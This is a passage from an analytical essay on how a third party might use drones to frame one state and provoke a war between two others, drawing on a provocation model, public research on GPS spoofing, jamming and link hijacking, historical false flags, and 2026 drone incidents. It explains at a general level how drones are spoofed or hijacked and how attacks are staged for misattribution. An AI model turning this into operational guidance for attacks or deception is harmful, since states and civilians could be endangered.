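Here *c* is the leader's own cost of being hawkish, which the rival doesn't know, *a* is the advantage of being hawkish against a dovish rival, and *h* is the harm of being caught unprepared. If the leader thinks the rival will be hawkish with probability *q*, then choosing to be hawkish instead of dovish is worth

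*a* − *c* + (*h* − *a*) × *q*.

When *h* is greater than *a*, the value of being hawkish rises with *q*, so each side's aggression makes the other's more attractive. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 2, *h* is 6 and the leader's cost *c* is 4. If the leader puts the chance of a hawkish rival at 25 per cent, being hawkish is worth −1 and the leader stays dovish. At 75 per cent it is worth +1, and the leader turns hawkish out of fear. A leader whose cost is below 2 is hawkish whatever the rival does, and one whose cost is above 6 is always dovish.

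Baliga and Sjöström then add a provocateur with influence in one of the countries. One of their examples is the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence agency, which they describe as sponsoring the militants who attacked India's parliament in 2001. In the model, the ISI knows how hawkish Pakistan's leader is, but India doesn't. The ISI wants Pakistan's leader to be hawkish and India to be dovish.

A provocation wouldn't change the behaviour of a Pakistani leader who is a committed hawk or a committed dove, so it would gain the ISI nothing and make India more hostile. The ISI therefore provokes only when the leader is a moderate whom fear could make hawkish. India can infer from an attack that Pakistan's leader is a moderate who is about to turn hawkish. India then turns hawkish too, unless its own leader is a committed dove. Pakistan's leader expects this and turns hawkish, as the ISI wanted.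 Each government correctly predicts the other's behaviour, but both would have been better off without the provocateur.

The ISI's restraint is also bad for peace. If no attack comes, India learns that Pakistan's leader is probably not one of those moderates, many of whom would have been dovish if left alone. So India becomes somewhat more hawkish than if the ISI did not exist, though less so than after an attack.

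After the Mumbai attacks of 2008, Indian officials clearly distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from the ISI. Baliga and Sjöström argue that provocation can work even when the target knows who is responsible. If they are right, better forensic methods will not remove the danger. Uncertainty about who acted increases it, because provocateurs gain power when others cannot tell their acts from those of the country's leaders.

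Domestic politics can make restraint harder because a leader who doesn't respond may look weak. The authors suggest that Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because of how he handled the Iranian hostage crisis. They add a reward for hitting back to the model and find that, if it is large enough and certain technical conditions hold, the two governments have no stable way to agree to ignore the provocation. A provocateur that doesn't know its own leader's mind is more likely to gain when tension is high. In a quiet period, it risks provoking the enemy while its own side remains dovish.

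The model fits C less well than it fits the ISI. C wants both A and B to be hawkish, so it would want to provoke them whatever B's leader was like. A would then learn nothing about B from an attack that everyone knew was C's, and would have no new reason to fear B. This could change if attacking had serious enough drawbacks for C to choose its moments carefully. Otherwise, C has more need to hide its role than the ISI does.

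A more serious limit is that provocation fails in the model when *h* is less than *a*, because each side then tends to back down if it expects the other to be tough. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2016) finds, using a later bargaining model, that this happens when conflict is very damaging or when moving first brings little advantage. Fear of nuclear war should therefore make provocation harder. C has a better chance in a naval clash that the first salvo may decide. Autonomous weapons could help C if they make striking first more valuable, but that depends on the weapons and the defences against them.

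### Multiplying the chances

Invented figures can show how much the five premises demand when they have to hold together. Suppose that C has decided to act. Let the chance that it stages the incident successfully be 0.5. If it does, let the chance that A blames B be 0.3, the chance that nobody corrects the mistake in time 0.3, and the chance that A's response grows into war 0.1. One attempt then leads to war with probability

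0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0045,

or about one in 220. If there are ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one leads to war is

1 − (1 − 0.0045)¹⁰ ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4 per cent. None of these numbers comes from data. But they show how a plot that nearly always fails could still be worth worrying about if enough people try it.

Autonomy could change several of the figures, and not always in C's favour. With more drones in service, C would have more to copy, but it would have fewer command links to hijack. The lack of a crew makes it easier to blame the wrong state, although a surviving flight log can help prevent that. Faster fighting leaves less time to correct a mistake. If autonomy doubled both the chance of misattribution and the chance that no correction came in time, the risk from ten attempts would rise to about 17 per cent. If better forensics halved the chance of misattribution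 and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to about 2.2 per cent. The chance that a response grows into war probably depends more on the two governments and their quarrel than on the weapon.

The number of attempts matters just as much, and it depends on how many third parties want a war and can afford to try to start one. With the original figures, fifty attempts would carry a risk of about 20 per cent. Low drone prices could therefore increase the danger more than sophisticated software does.

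The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Hostility between A and B makes A more likely to blame B, less willing to listen to B's denial and readier to retaliate hard. Multiplying estimates made for an ordinary week would therefore understate the risk in a crisis, which is when C would act.

Ten attempts are also unlikely to be independent. If each has a 0.0045 chance of success overall, the total risk cannot exceed 4.5 per cent, and it could be as low as 0.45 per cent if all ten would succeed or fail together. The larger uncertainty is how one failure affects the next attempt. If governments learn from each exposed plot, and each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, the total risk from ten attempts is about 0.9 per cent. But a failed plot may instead leave both sides angrier and more heavily armed. If each failure raises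 the next attempt's chance by a quarter, the total risk is about 14 per cent.

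## Spoofing and hijacking a real uncrewed system

C could turn one of B's own drones against the frigate in several ways. It could jam the signals the drone depends on, feed the drone a false position, take over the link or ground station through which B commands it, or cause its software to misinterpret camera images. Researchers and armed forces have shown that each method is possible to some extent. The methods require different skills and leave different evidence, and disrupting a drone's flight is much easier than steering the drone to a chosen point.

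### Jamming

A jammer only has to broadcast noise on the receiver's frequency, so the attacker needs enough power and must be close enough to the target, but doesn't need to know anything about the drone's software. Satellite signals are the easiest to drown out because they are faint. Ukraine received GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells from the United States in March 2022 and valued their precision. A year later, according to the Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*, Russian jamming suddenly caused them to start missing.

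When a jammer blocks a drone's signals, the operator loses the position fix or the video. Other receivers nearby, such as those on a passing airliner, usually fail at the same time, which helps investigators rule out a fault inside the drone. Monitoring stations can take bearings on the jammer while it transmits. The drone's log, if it survives, may show only a gap where the signal was lost.

Jamming works less well against drones built to resist it. At a NATO test range in Latvia, more than 90 per cent of electronic warfare products failed in the first round of trials, according to UK Defence Journal. Many had been designed to stop commercial drones, but the test drones hopped between non-standard frequencies.

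### False navigation signals

Spoofing takes more skill than jamming, because the attacker has to time the counterfeit signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. The victim also gets less warning, since the drone still reports a position that looks valid.

The best-known public test took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. A University of Texas team led by the engineer Todd Humphreys attacked its own Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long. Police forces used the model, which cost about $80,000. The Department of Homeland Security had agreed to the test on condition that the team supply everything, including the target drone, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

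*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how a team spoofed a drone from a hilltop 620 metres away while its autopilot held it in a hover about 60 feet up. The false signals matched the real ones so closely that the drone's receiver switched to them without an obvious interruption. When the team made the reported position drift, the autopilot corrected by flying the opposite way. In the final three runs, the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it dropped towards the ground.

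The University of Texas at Austin, in *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, called this the first unequivocal demonstration that outsiders could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. But it was a friendly test in which the team knew exactly where the drone was, a safety pilot stood by, and the drone relied on the unencrypted civilian signal. Control lasted only a short time. Two years later, in a fuller analysis, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) described their control in the field as rudimentary.

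Humphreys's laboratory repeated the attack in June 2013 on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. Two researchers on the upper deck sent false signals to the ship's antennas. The bridge display showed the yacht drifting off course, so the crew corrected the heading, which actually took it off course. The chart still showed a straight line, and no alarm sounded. The researchers were on board with the captain's permission, and an enemy would find it hard to get that access. But the test showed that a human at the controls provides little protection if they trust the same instrument as the autopilot.

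Spoofing can leave evidence in the timing and strength of the signals, if someone recorded them. A log that stores only the calculated position may show a smooth, plausible but false track. Radar is then important because it measures the drone's position independently.

### The capture of an American RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone, with little visible damage. Iran first said it had shot the drone down. An Iranian engineer then told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's command link, which made it head home on autopilot. He said they had also fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead of Afghanistan. American officials said the drone's operators had lost control of it over western Afghanistan and blamed a malfunction.

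Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian account highly questionable. A CIA drone should have used the encrypted military GPS signal, which is extremely hard to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran might have jammed the military signal so that the drone fell back on the civilian one. That would have worked only if the designers had programmed this fallback, and there is no public evidence that they did.

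The aircraft's good condition is the best argument for the Iranian version, since a drone that fails might be expected to break up. The undercarriage was damaged, though, which the engineer attributed to a height difference of a few metres between the landing site and the home base. A drone that lost its link, malfunctioned and glided down onto flat desert could look much the same. Iran may also have jammed the link, after which the drone failed without further interference. The drone's memory and the American telemetry might settle the matter, but neither government has published them. Both governments also had a reason to prefer their own version, because Iran wanted credit for a feat of electronic warfare and the United States did not want to admit that Iran had achieved one.

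### Taking over the link or the ground station

An attacker who takes over the command link can send orders that the drone accepts as its operator's. On a cheap drone with an unprotected link, this may require little more than knowing the command format. A military link normally uses encryption, so the attacker needs the keys or a way into the operator's computers.

Two American cases show weaknesses in these systems, although neither led to the loss of an aircraft. In 2009 it emerged that insurgents in Iraq had been using cheap software to record unencrypted video from Predator drones, but they could not steer the aircraft. In 2011 a virus that recorded keystrokes infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew drones abroad. The Air Force said the crews never lost the ability to fly safely.

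If C took over the radio link, B's operator would probably notice that the drone had stopped obeying, and a listening post might record C's transmitter. A compromised ground station would be more dangerous for B, because the order to attack would come from B's own antenna with B's encryption. Both the drone's log and A's intercepts would show a valid command. Most of the evidence in B's favour, such as malicious software or an unexplained login, would be on B's computers. Compromising the ground station would frame B more convincingly than any other method here, but it is probably also the hardest, since C would need to get deep inside a military network undetected.

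### Deceiving the perception software

The fourth kind of interference changes what the sensors detect without altering the radio signals. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a neural network classify it as a different sign. In their test from a moving car, the attack worked in about 85 per cent of the video frames. They knew how the network worked, which an outside attacker might not.

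Cruder methods require less knowledge. In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers, and Schuyler Moore, an American military technology official, later said that tyres could make it hard for image-matching software to recognise an aircraft. But hiding a target is easier than creating one. To make B's drone attack the frigate, C would have to know what B had trained the software to look for and make the frigate resemble it, or have tampered with the training data.

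The drone's operator might see nothing wrong, because all the components would work and the log would show a high-confidence identification of the wrong object. The best evidence would be the stored images, if the drone kept any, and whatever the attacker had painted or attached.

### Warships that were somewhere else

An attacker can also falsify the tracking data that others see without interfering with a vessel or its instruments. On the night of 18 June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol harbour, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Harbour webcams showed that both ships stayed in Odesa all night, as the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported at the time.

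The websites rely on the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their names and positions by radio. Receivers have no reliable way to check who sent a message, so somebody could supply false messages in the two ships' names. The researcher Bjorn Bergman found similar false tracks for nearly a hundred warships since August 2020, and disproved some of them with satellite photographs. Nobody has publicly established who created the false tracks.

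Russian commanders had their own radar, so they were unlikely to be fooled. But on 23 June *Defender* did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. If the false track had appeared that day, the public would have found it much harder to work out how close the ship had come. A false track takes few resources to create and might give a catalyst supporting evidence for an incident staged by other means.

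### Why straying is easier than steering

To make a drone stray, an attacker only has to disturb its navigation enough. Directing it to a chosen place requires much more information. An autopilot flies until the reported position matches the programmed destination. If a spoofer adds an error *e* to the reported position, a drone bound for *T* ends up at

*T* − *e*.

The attacker therefore has to know the destination, which is normally secret, and keep the error exactly right until the end. On 25 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Its intended target may have been the Russian port of Ust-Luga, according to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). The chimney is about ten metres wide and roughly 45 kilometres from the port, so a spoofer aiming for it would have needed an offset correct to within about five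 metres, or one part in 9,000. Bad luck is a much better explanation for the hit than deliberate spoofing.

The alternative is to follow the drone and keep adjusting the false signals. Shepard and colleagues explain that this requires knowing the drone's true position in real time to within metres, modelling how its autopilot reacts and estimating its intended path. They found it easy to make a drone crash but very hard to control one finely. On a long flight, the drone may also leave the transmitter's range, recover the real signals and correct its course.

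C might therefore be able to push one of B's patrol drones into A's waters, and that alone could cause trouble in a crisis. Hitting the moving frigate would take either luck or a sensor on the drone that could find the ship by itself.

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

The largest body of real evidence comes from 2026, when Ukraine repeatedly attacked oil ports and refineries in north-western Russia and some of its drones came down in NATO countries. These were mainly long-range drones flying programmed routes, although the authorities have not identified every model. In July, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported that every drone in the war still needed at least one human operator and some used elements of machine vision.

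The basic facts took time to establish. Lithuania's radar missed the drone that crashed there on 23 March. When another hit the Auvere chimney two days later, *Russian drone strikes Estonia power plant chimney, authorities say* (Georgiou Daniel, 2026) called it Russian because Estonia's security service had reported that it came from Russia. The drone was Ukrainian but had come from Russian airspace. On 29 March a Finnish fighter pilot identified a drone as a Liutyi, a Ukrainian strike drone. Photographs of the wreckage later showed that it was a Chaika, a decoy of similar shape and about half the size (Militarnyi, *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones*, 2026).

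The most serious incident came on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia and an empty oil tank was hit in Rēzekne. The Latvian government blamed Moscow and summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires, even though the drones were Ukrainian. The public wanted to know why nobody had stopped them, and within a week the defence minister and the prime minister had resigned, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace after being diverted* (2026).

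Governments agreed that Russian electronic warfare probably played a part, but they disagreed about whether Russia had sent the drones there on purpose.

Ukraine became more certain over time. In March it apologised to Finland and called Russian interference the most likely cause, DW reported. In May its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said investigations had "proved" that Russia was deliberately diverting the drones, according to Ukrinform's *Drone incidents in Latvia caused by Russian EW, Ukraine's FM Sybiha says*.

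**Finland** was more careful. In ArcticToday's *Finland reports territorial violation by drones, at least one from Ukraine*, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said only that Russian jamming could explain the drift. Investigators who examined four drones found in March and April reported in September that Ukraine had not aimed them at Finland. They concluded that strong satellite-navigation interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had sent the drones off course. The findings, reported in Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), attribute no intention to Russia.

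Estonian officials explained the drones differently at different times. The defence official Liisa Tagel said in RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone* that they had either strayed or been diverted. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026) reported that by 22 May the foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, was accusing Russia of steering them deliberately. In December the defence minister, Martin Herem, listed human or technical errors in route-setting alongside electronic interference and damage from Russian air defences.

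In *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, the Latvian Ministry of Defence held Russia responsible for the Rēzekne incident while the origin of the drones was still unconfirmed. It argued that Russia had caused the danger by attacking Ukraine and using electronic warfare against the counter-attacks. This argument did not require showing that anyone had aimed the drones. When Latvian forces reported shooting down another drone in August, they said it had "most likely" been affected by Russian electronic warfare.

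Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said that Russia was deliberately redirecting the drones, according to The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* (2026).

Russia's defence ministry instead accused Ukraine of attacking St Petersburg through Latvian airspace, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Latvia rejected the accusation, and Meduza found no independent confirmation.

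The evidence that many of the drones were Ukrainian is strong, because Ukraine acknowledged several of them and investigators examined the wreckage. The evidence of heavy Russian interference in the region is also good. Neither shows that Russia chose where the drones went, since a state jamming signals to protect its ports could divert drones by accident.

An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War told The Independent that the diversions might be accidental, but that Moscow might also want to create friction between Ukraine and the Baltic states or an excuse to violate their airspace. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British research institute, pointed out that such operations cost Moscow almost nothing. If Russia did steer the drones, the episode resembles a catalyst's plot to frame Ukraine. However, Russia was already at war with Ukraine and may have wanted a quarrel between its opponents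 rather than a second war.

The technical case for deliberate steering is weaker. BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026), which relays an article in The Telegraph, describes a transmitter in Kaliningrad that jams the real signal, then supplies a false one. The drone's receiver places it too far inside Russia, so the autopilot turns west. That could work in principle, but Kaliningrad is more than 400 kilometres from Rēzekne. Because of the Earth's curve, a ground transmitter has a line of sight to a drone flying at 1,000 metres only within about 130 kilometres, or somewhat further if the transmitter is on a tall mast. Any direct interference near Rēzekne must have come from closer.

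Herem's figures also fit accidental entry fairly well. Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), while Ukraine had used thousands against nearby targets in Russia. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the 39 entries would equal less than 2 per cent of that number, and most lasted just a few minutes. The figures don't rule out a deliberate campaign, which could also be small. One drone that reached Estonia on 11 November, after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, still had no confirmed explanation.

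Better tracking would help, because Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so for some flights nobody can compare the drone's real path with the one in its memory. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reported that Latvia's military did not identify the drone's origin after an incursion on 27 November. Latvian investigators had earlier considered whether two other missing drones might belong to a third party conducting hybrid warfare, according to a text published by the EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament. No public evidence supports that idea, but the investigators were right to consider it.

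### What autonomy changes

An autonomous drone may have no command link for C to seize, but then it has no operator watching the video who might notice that the coastline looks wrong. Its behaviour depends entirely on its sensors and software, so an attacker who corrupts those may face no other check.

The Rēzekne strike may be an example. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for uncrewed systems, said that two stray drones had hit the same point at the oil depot. He suggested that they had software to look for certain targets and found tanks resembling those in Russia. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) presents this as only one possible version, without official confirmation. If he is right, interference with navigation brought the drones to the wrong country and their software then picked the target.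 A catalyst could exploit that combination without steering the drones precisely, as long as the right kind of target was nearby.

Autonomy can also protect a drone from spoofing. Software can find the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored maps, a method that false radio signals cannot affect. It works poorly over open sea, in cloud or above featureless forest, and Kairišs noted that a lost drone cannot distinguish a Latvian forest from a Russian one.

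### Defences and their limits

Shepard and colleagues warned that no defence against spoofing is foolproof. A receiver can flag suspiciously strong signals, but a careful spoofer keeps the fake signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. Special antennas can measure the direction a signal comes from, but they add cost and weight. Digital signatures let a receiver confirm that a navigation message is genuine, and Europe's Galileo satellites began offering them as an operational service in 2025. Signatures don't prevent jamming, and an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay.

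Optical fibre can replace the radio link, so jammers cannot cut the operator's control of the drone. Russia was the first to use small attack drones guided this way, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). These drones have to carry and unspool the whole cable, which rules out flights of a thousand kilometres. Encryption protects radio links over longer distances, but not against an intruder who already controls the ground station.

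An operator could also program a drone never to arm its warhead outside a permitted area. That would prevent many accidents, but it relies on the drone's estimate of its own position. If a spoofed drone were over Latvia but its software placed it over Russia, the warhead would arm as programmed. A separate position check using inertial sensors or a camera would make this less likely. The designer would still have to decide what the drone should do when the position sources disagree, and turning back is not safe if the drone cannot determine the direction of its return route.

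## False flags, look-alike drones and proxy forces

If C can get hold of a drone that looks like B's, it can launch the drone at the frigate from a fishing boat without hacking anything. The drone's navigation would work normally, and the wreckage would look like B's.

A false flag is an act staged so that someone else gets the blame. The name comes from the old naval trick of flying another country's colours to get close to an enemy. People now use the term loosely and often confuse four situations, which the frigate example can illustrate. C may have attacked with a copy of B's drone to frame B. A may have attacked its own ship to create an excuse for war with B. B may have given a drone to a militia, which launched it while B denied knowing about it. Or B may have launched the drone itself and then accused C of framing it.

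C's plot and A's attack on itself are both false flags, but only C's could start a catalytic war, because A would be a party to the war it started. If the militia claims its attack under its own name, the attack isn't a false flag, because B is hiding its role without framing anyone innocent. If B is guilty and claims the attack was a false flag, that claim is its only deception.

Each possibility requires different evidence. To expose C, investigators have to find out where the copy came from. To expose A, they probably need a witness inside A's own forces. To connect B with the militia's attack, they need evidence of orders, payments or training, because supplying a weapon doesn't prove that the supplier chose the target. A false claim that an attack was a false flag is as hard to check as any other denial.

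### The staged incidents of the 1930s

On 18 September 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in Manchuria. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked the local garrison that night and went on to occupy Manchuria. The government in Tokyo had not ordered any of this. A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton concluded a year later that the Japanese operations were not legitimate self-defence, but by then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

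On 31 August 1939 a small SS team posing as Polish insurgents seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, in Germany near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it didn't matter whether anyone believed it.

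Three months later, on 26 November, the Soviet Union said that Finnish artillery had shelled the Soviet border village of Mainila and killed four soldiers. Finland replied that the shots had come from the Soviet side and proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union refused and invaded on 30 November. Historians generally think that Soviet forces fired the shells, and the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found no losses in the Soviet units' records.

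None of these incidents was catalytic in the strict sense, because the side that staged each incident also fought the war. Mukden comes closest, since a group of officers drew their own government into a conflict it had not chosen. Those officers resemble the ISI in Baliga and Sjöström's model more than they resemble C.

The forgeries were also fairly crude, but this hardly mattered because Germany and the Soviet Union had already decided to attack. A catalyst would need more convincing forgeries.

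In July 1954, Israel acted as a third party and tried to frame someone else. Its military intelligence service had a ring of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs at American and other sites in Cairo and Alexandria. The planners hoped that Western governments would blame Egyptian militants. One bomb ignited early in a young man's pocket outside an Alexandria cinema, and the police soon caught most of the ring. Even this wasn't an attempt at catalytic war, since the aim was to keep British troops at the Suez Canal.

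### Operation Northwoods

In March 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, a set of possible pretexts for invading Cuba. The most elaborate used a drone. Technicians would paint and number an aircraft as a duplicate of a civil aircraft owned by a CIA front company in Miami, and convert the original into a drone. Selected passengers would board the duplicate under false names. The two aircraft would meet south of Florida, where the duplicate would descend to a very low altitude and fly to a military airfield. The drone would continue on the filed flight plan. Over Cuba it would broadcast a distress call about an attack by Cuban fighters, and then a radio signal would blow it up.

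The planners wanted civil aviation radio stations around the region to hear the distress call, because the stations would then tell Washington what had happened and Washington would not have to persuade anyone. The stations would have reported honestly and independently, but all of them would have been wrong because they were relaying the same false transmission. Investigators might have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

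The drone in this plan needed only radio control and a recorded voice, not autonomy. The Kennedy administration rejected the proposals, and they became public only in the late 1990s.

Another proposal came closer to catalytic war. Aircraft disguised as Cuban would burn sugar-cane fields in the Dominican Republic at night, and investigators would find Soviet-bloc incendiaries. The plan would have met the strict definition if the United States had wanted Cuba and the Dominican Republic to fight each other while it stayed out, but the planners wanted a pretext for an American invasion.

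### LUCAS and the Shahed

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used a new drone, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), in combat for the first time. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* describes it as a near-copy of Iran's Shahed-136. The Americans were proud of this, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told reporters that his side had captured an Iranian drone and "pulled the guts out" (EurAsian Times, *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine*, 2026).

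LUCAS is most likely an armed version of the FLM 136, according to Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*. The FLM 136 is a target drone designed to look like a Shahed so that air-defence crews can practise realistically before they face one.

LUCAS is not an exact copy of the Shahed, however. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reports that the drone is about three metres long, with a 2.4-metre wingspan and a Starlink antenna that lets an operator watch live video and switch targets. StratNews Global's *Drone War, Where Everybody Is Copying From Everybody Else* puts its explosive load at about 18 kilograms, compared with 30 to 50 for the Shahed, and its range at about 800 kilometres, compared with more than 1,900. LUCAS can also be remotely piloted, unlike the basic Shahed. A witness on the ground at night would struggle to tell the two drones apart, but an examiner with a reasonable amount of wreckage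 should be able to.

Iran began alleging false flags before it mentioned LUCAS. On 5 March drones hit the airport terminal in Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran, and injured four people. Azerbaijani prosecutors said two drones had come from Iranian territory. Iran denied this and blamed Israel. On 9 March its foreign ministry spokesman also denied attacks on Turkey and Cyprus and suggested some of the strikes "may have been staged", according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran denies striking Turkey, Azerbaijan and Cyprus, says 'false flag'* (2026).

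On 15 March, Iran's joint military command accused the United States and Israel of using LUCAS drones against targets in Turkey, Kuwait and Iraq so that Iran would be blamed. The Express Tribune's *Iran alerts region to US-Israel ‘deceptive, satanic’ drone plot to frame Tehran* (2026) quotes the command as saying that the plot aimed to create mistrust between Iran and its neighbours, an aim short of war. A plot to make Turkey or Kuwait fight Iran would have been close to catalytic, although the supposed catalyst was already at war with Iran.

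Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated the charge in an interview published the same day. Shafaq News' *Araghchi accuses US of using Iran‑style drones to attack Arab states* reported that he also offered to form a joint committee with countries in the region to examine the sites. He made a similar offer to Turkey on 31 March, according to Libnanews' *Iran's foreign minister* (2026).

Koha's *Iran* noted that the command provided no evidence, and neither did Araghchi. The closest thing to support, reported in New Kerala's *Iran Accuses US, Israel of False-Flag Drone Attacks Using Copied Tech* (2026), was a reference to foreign officials who had confirmed that some of the strikes did not come from Iran. That may well be true, but it doesn't implicate the United States, because Iran-backed militias in Iraq were also launching drones. On the night of 4 March one of them, Saraya Awliya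 al-Dam, claimed an attack on Erbil in which falling debris reportedly injured up to two people. The command also argued that Iran always claims its own strikes in official statements, but this is weak evidence if Iran would leave out the embarrassing ones.

CENTCOM rejected the accusation, saying that Iran had fired thousands of drones and missiles at its neighbours and that American attack drones were hitting only Iranian military targets (Phillips, 2026, *CENTCOM*). The denial came from the accused party, and American statements in this war were not always reliable either. The United States had suggested that an Iranian missile caused a deadly strike on the Iranian town of Lamerd on the first day of the war, but six weapons experts who separately examined the footage for BBC News (2026) disputed that.

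The independent evidence is thin but points to Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm in wars, reviewed twenty sources on the Nakhchivan strike. Except for Iranian officials, every source that named an attacker named Iran. Airwars lists the Iranian military only as the "suspected belligerent", which seems right, because many of those sources may have been repeating the Azerbaijani government. Azerbaijan's prosecutors said they were investigating the drones' origin and flight path, and their published findings would be better evidence than more news reports. No independent investigator has reported finding LUCAS parts at any of the places Iran named.

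The accusation fits the Turkish incidents especially badly. Iran International's *Iran warns of false-flag operations in call with Turkey* (2026) reports that the attacks there on 4 and 30 March involved ballistic missiles, and that NATO intercepted the second, which had come from Iran. A ballistic missile cannot be mistaken for a propeller drone, so even proof that LUCAS had hit Kuwait would not explain the incidents in Turkey.

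The offer of a joint inquiry counts slightly in Iran's favour. Finland made the same offer over Mainila and was innocent. But a guilty government can also make it if it expects a refusal or a long argument about who sits on the committee. Iran could have made its offer more convincing by publishing photographs of LUCAS parts from one of the sites, or launch records for the nights in question. The claim that the United States framed Iran with LUCAS remains an unsupported allegation by a government that was attacking several of its neighbours at the time.

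Finding a LUCAS in one of these countries would not prove the allegation either. Militarnyi reported that a video showed one lying in the Iraqi desert by 2 March. It may have malfunctioned or gone off course, since Iraq lies between Iran and several of the places American forces operate from.

By June Iran was explaining damage at Kuwait's airport differently, alleging an accident rather than a false flag. It blamed an American interceptor missile, while CENTCOM blamed Iranian drones, according to Arab Times' *CENTCOM Calls Iran Claim ‘False,’ Reaffirms Iranian Drone Attack on Kuwait Airport* (2026).

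The United States made Iranian denials more plausible by fielding LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed drone. Before LUCAS, Iran would have had to explain how someone else came to be flying a Shahed around the Gulf. Now it could point to an American admiral boasting about the copy. Any government that copies an enemy's weapon should expect people to doubt it when it says it has found that weapon in the wreckage.

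### From the type of drone to its user

A drone's type is weak evidence of who launched it, most plainly because different forces use similar designs. StratNews Global traces the Shahed's shape to a German anti-radar drone of the 1980s. Iran has since supplied versions to Hezbollah and the Houthis, and the United States now has a similar drone called LUCAS. Russia builds its own version, at about 18,540 a year according to an Institute for Science and International Security estimate reported by Defense One. A blurred photograph of a small delta-wing drone could therefore show one launched by any of at least five users.

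Because drones are exported, identifying a drone's maker does not establish who used it, even when the wreckage is in perfect condition. Ukrainian specialists who took apart a Shahed-101 shot down over Ukraine found that every part was Iranian, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine inspects Russia’s new Shahed-101*. They had identified the manufacturer correctly, but the attacker was Russia.

Individual parts travel even further. A Russian drone that killed two people in Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026 contained newly made components from the United States and other countries, according to a Ukrainian forensic analysis reported by Daly (2026). In the same month, investigators found a Russian navigation module in the drone that hit the British base at Akrotiri, Cyprus. Investigators can use such parts to trace a supply chain, but a part's country of origin does not establish who launched the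 drone.

Captured weapons are the hardest to deal with because everything about them is genuine. LUCAS began with a captured drone. METIS's *UAV event in Iran, Islamic Republic of on Sat 18th July 2026* (2026) records an unverified report that fishermen pulled a LUCAS out of the Strait of Hormuz in July, so Iran may now have one. If Iran repaired or copied it, investigators might find an American-looking drone that the United States had not launched.

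The table uses invented figures for the frigate to show how little A can learn about an impostor from the type. It gives A's belief about the attacker before it looks at the wreckage, the chance that each attacker would have used B's model, and A's belief after it recognises that model.

| Attacker | Belief before | Chance of using B's model | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | 60% | 88% |
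| C, framing B | 5% | 100% | 9% |
| Someone else | 15% | 10% | 3% |

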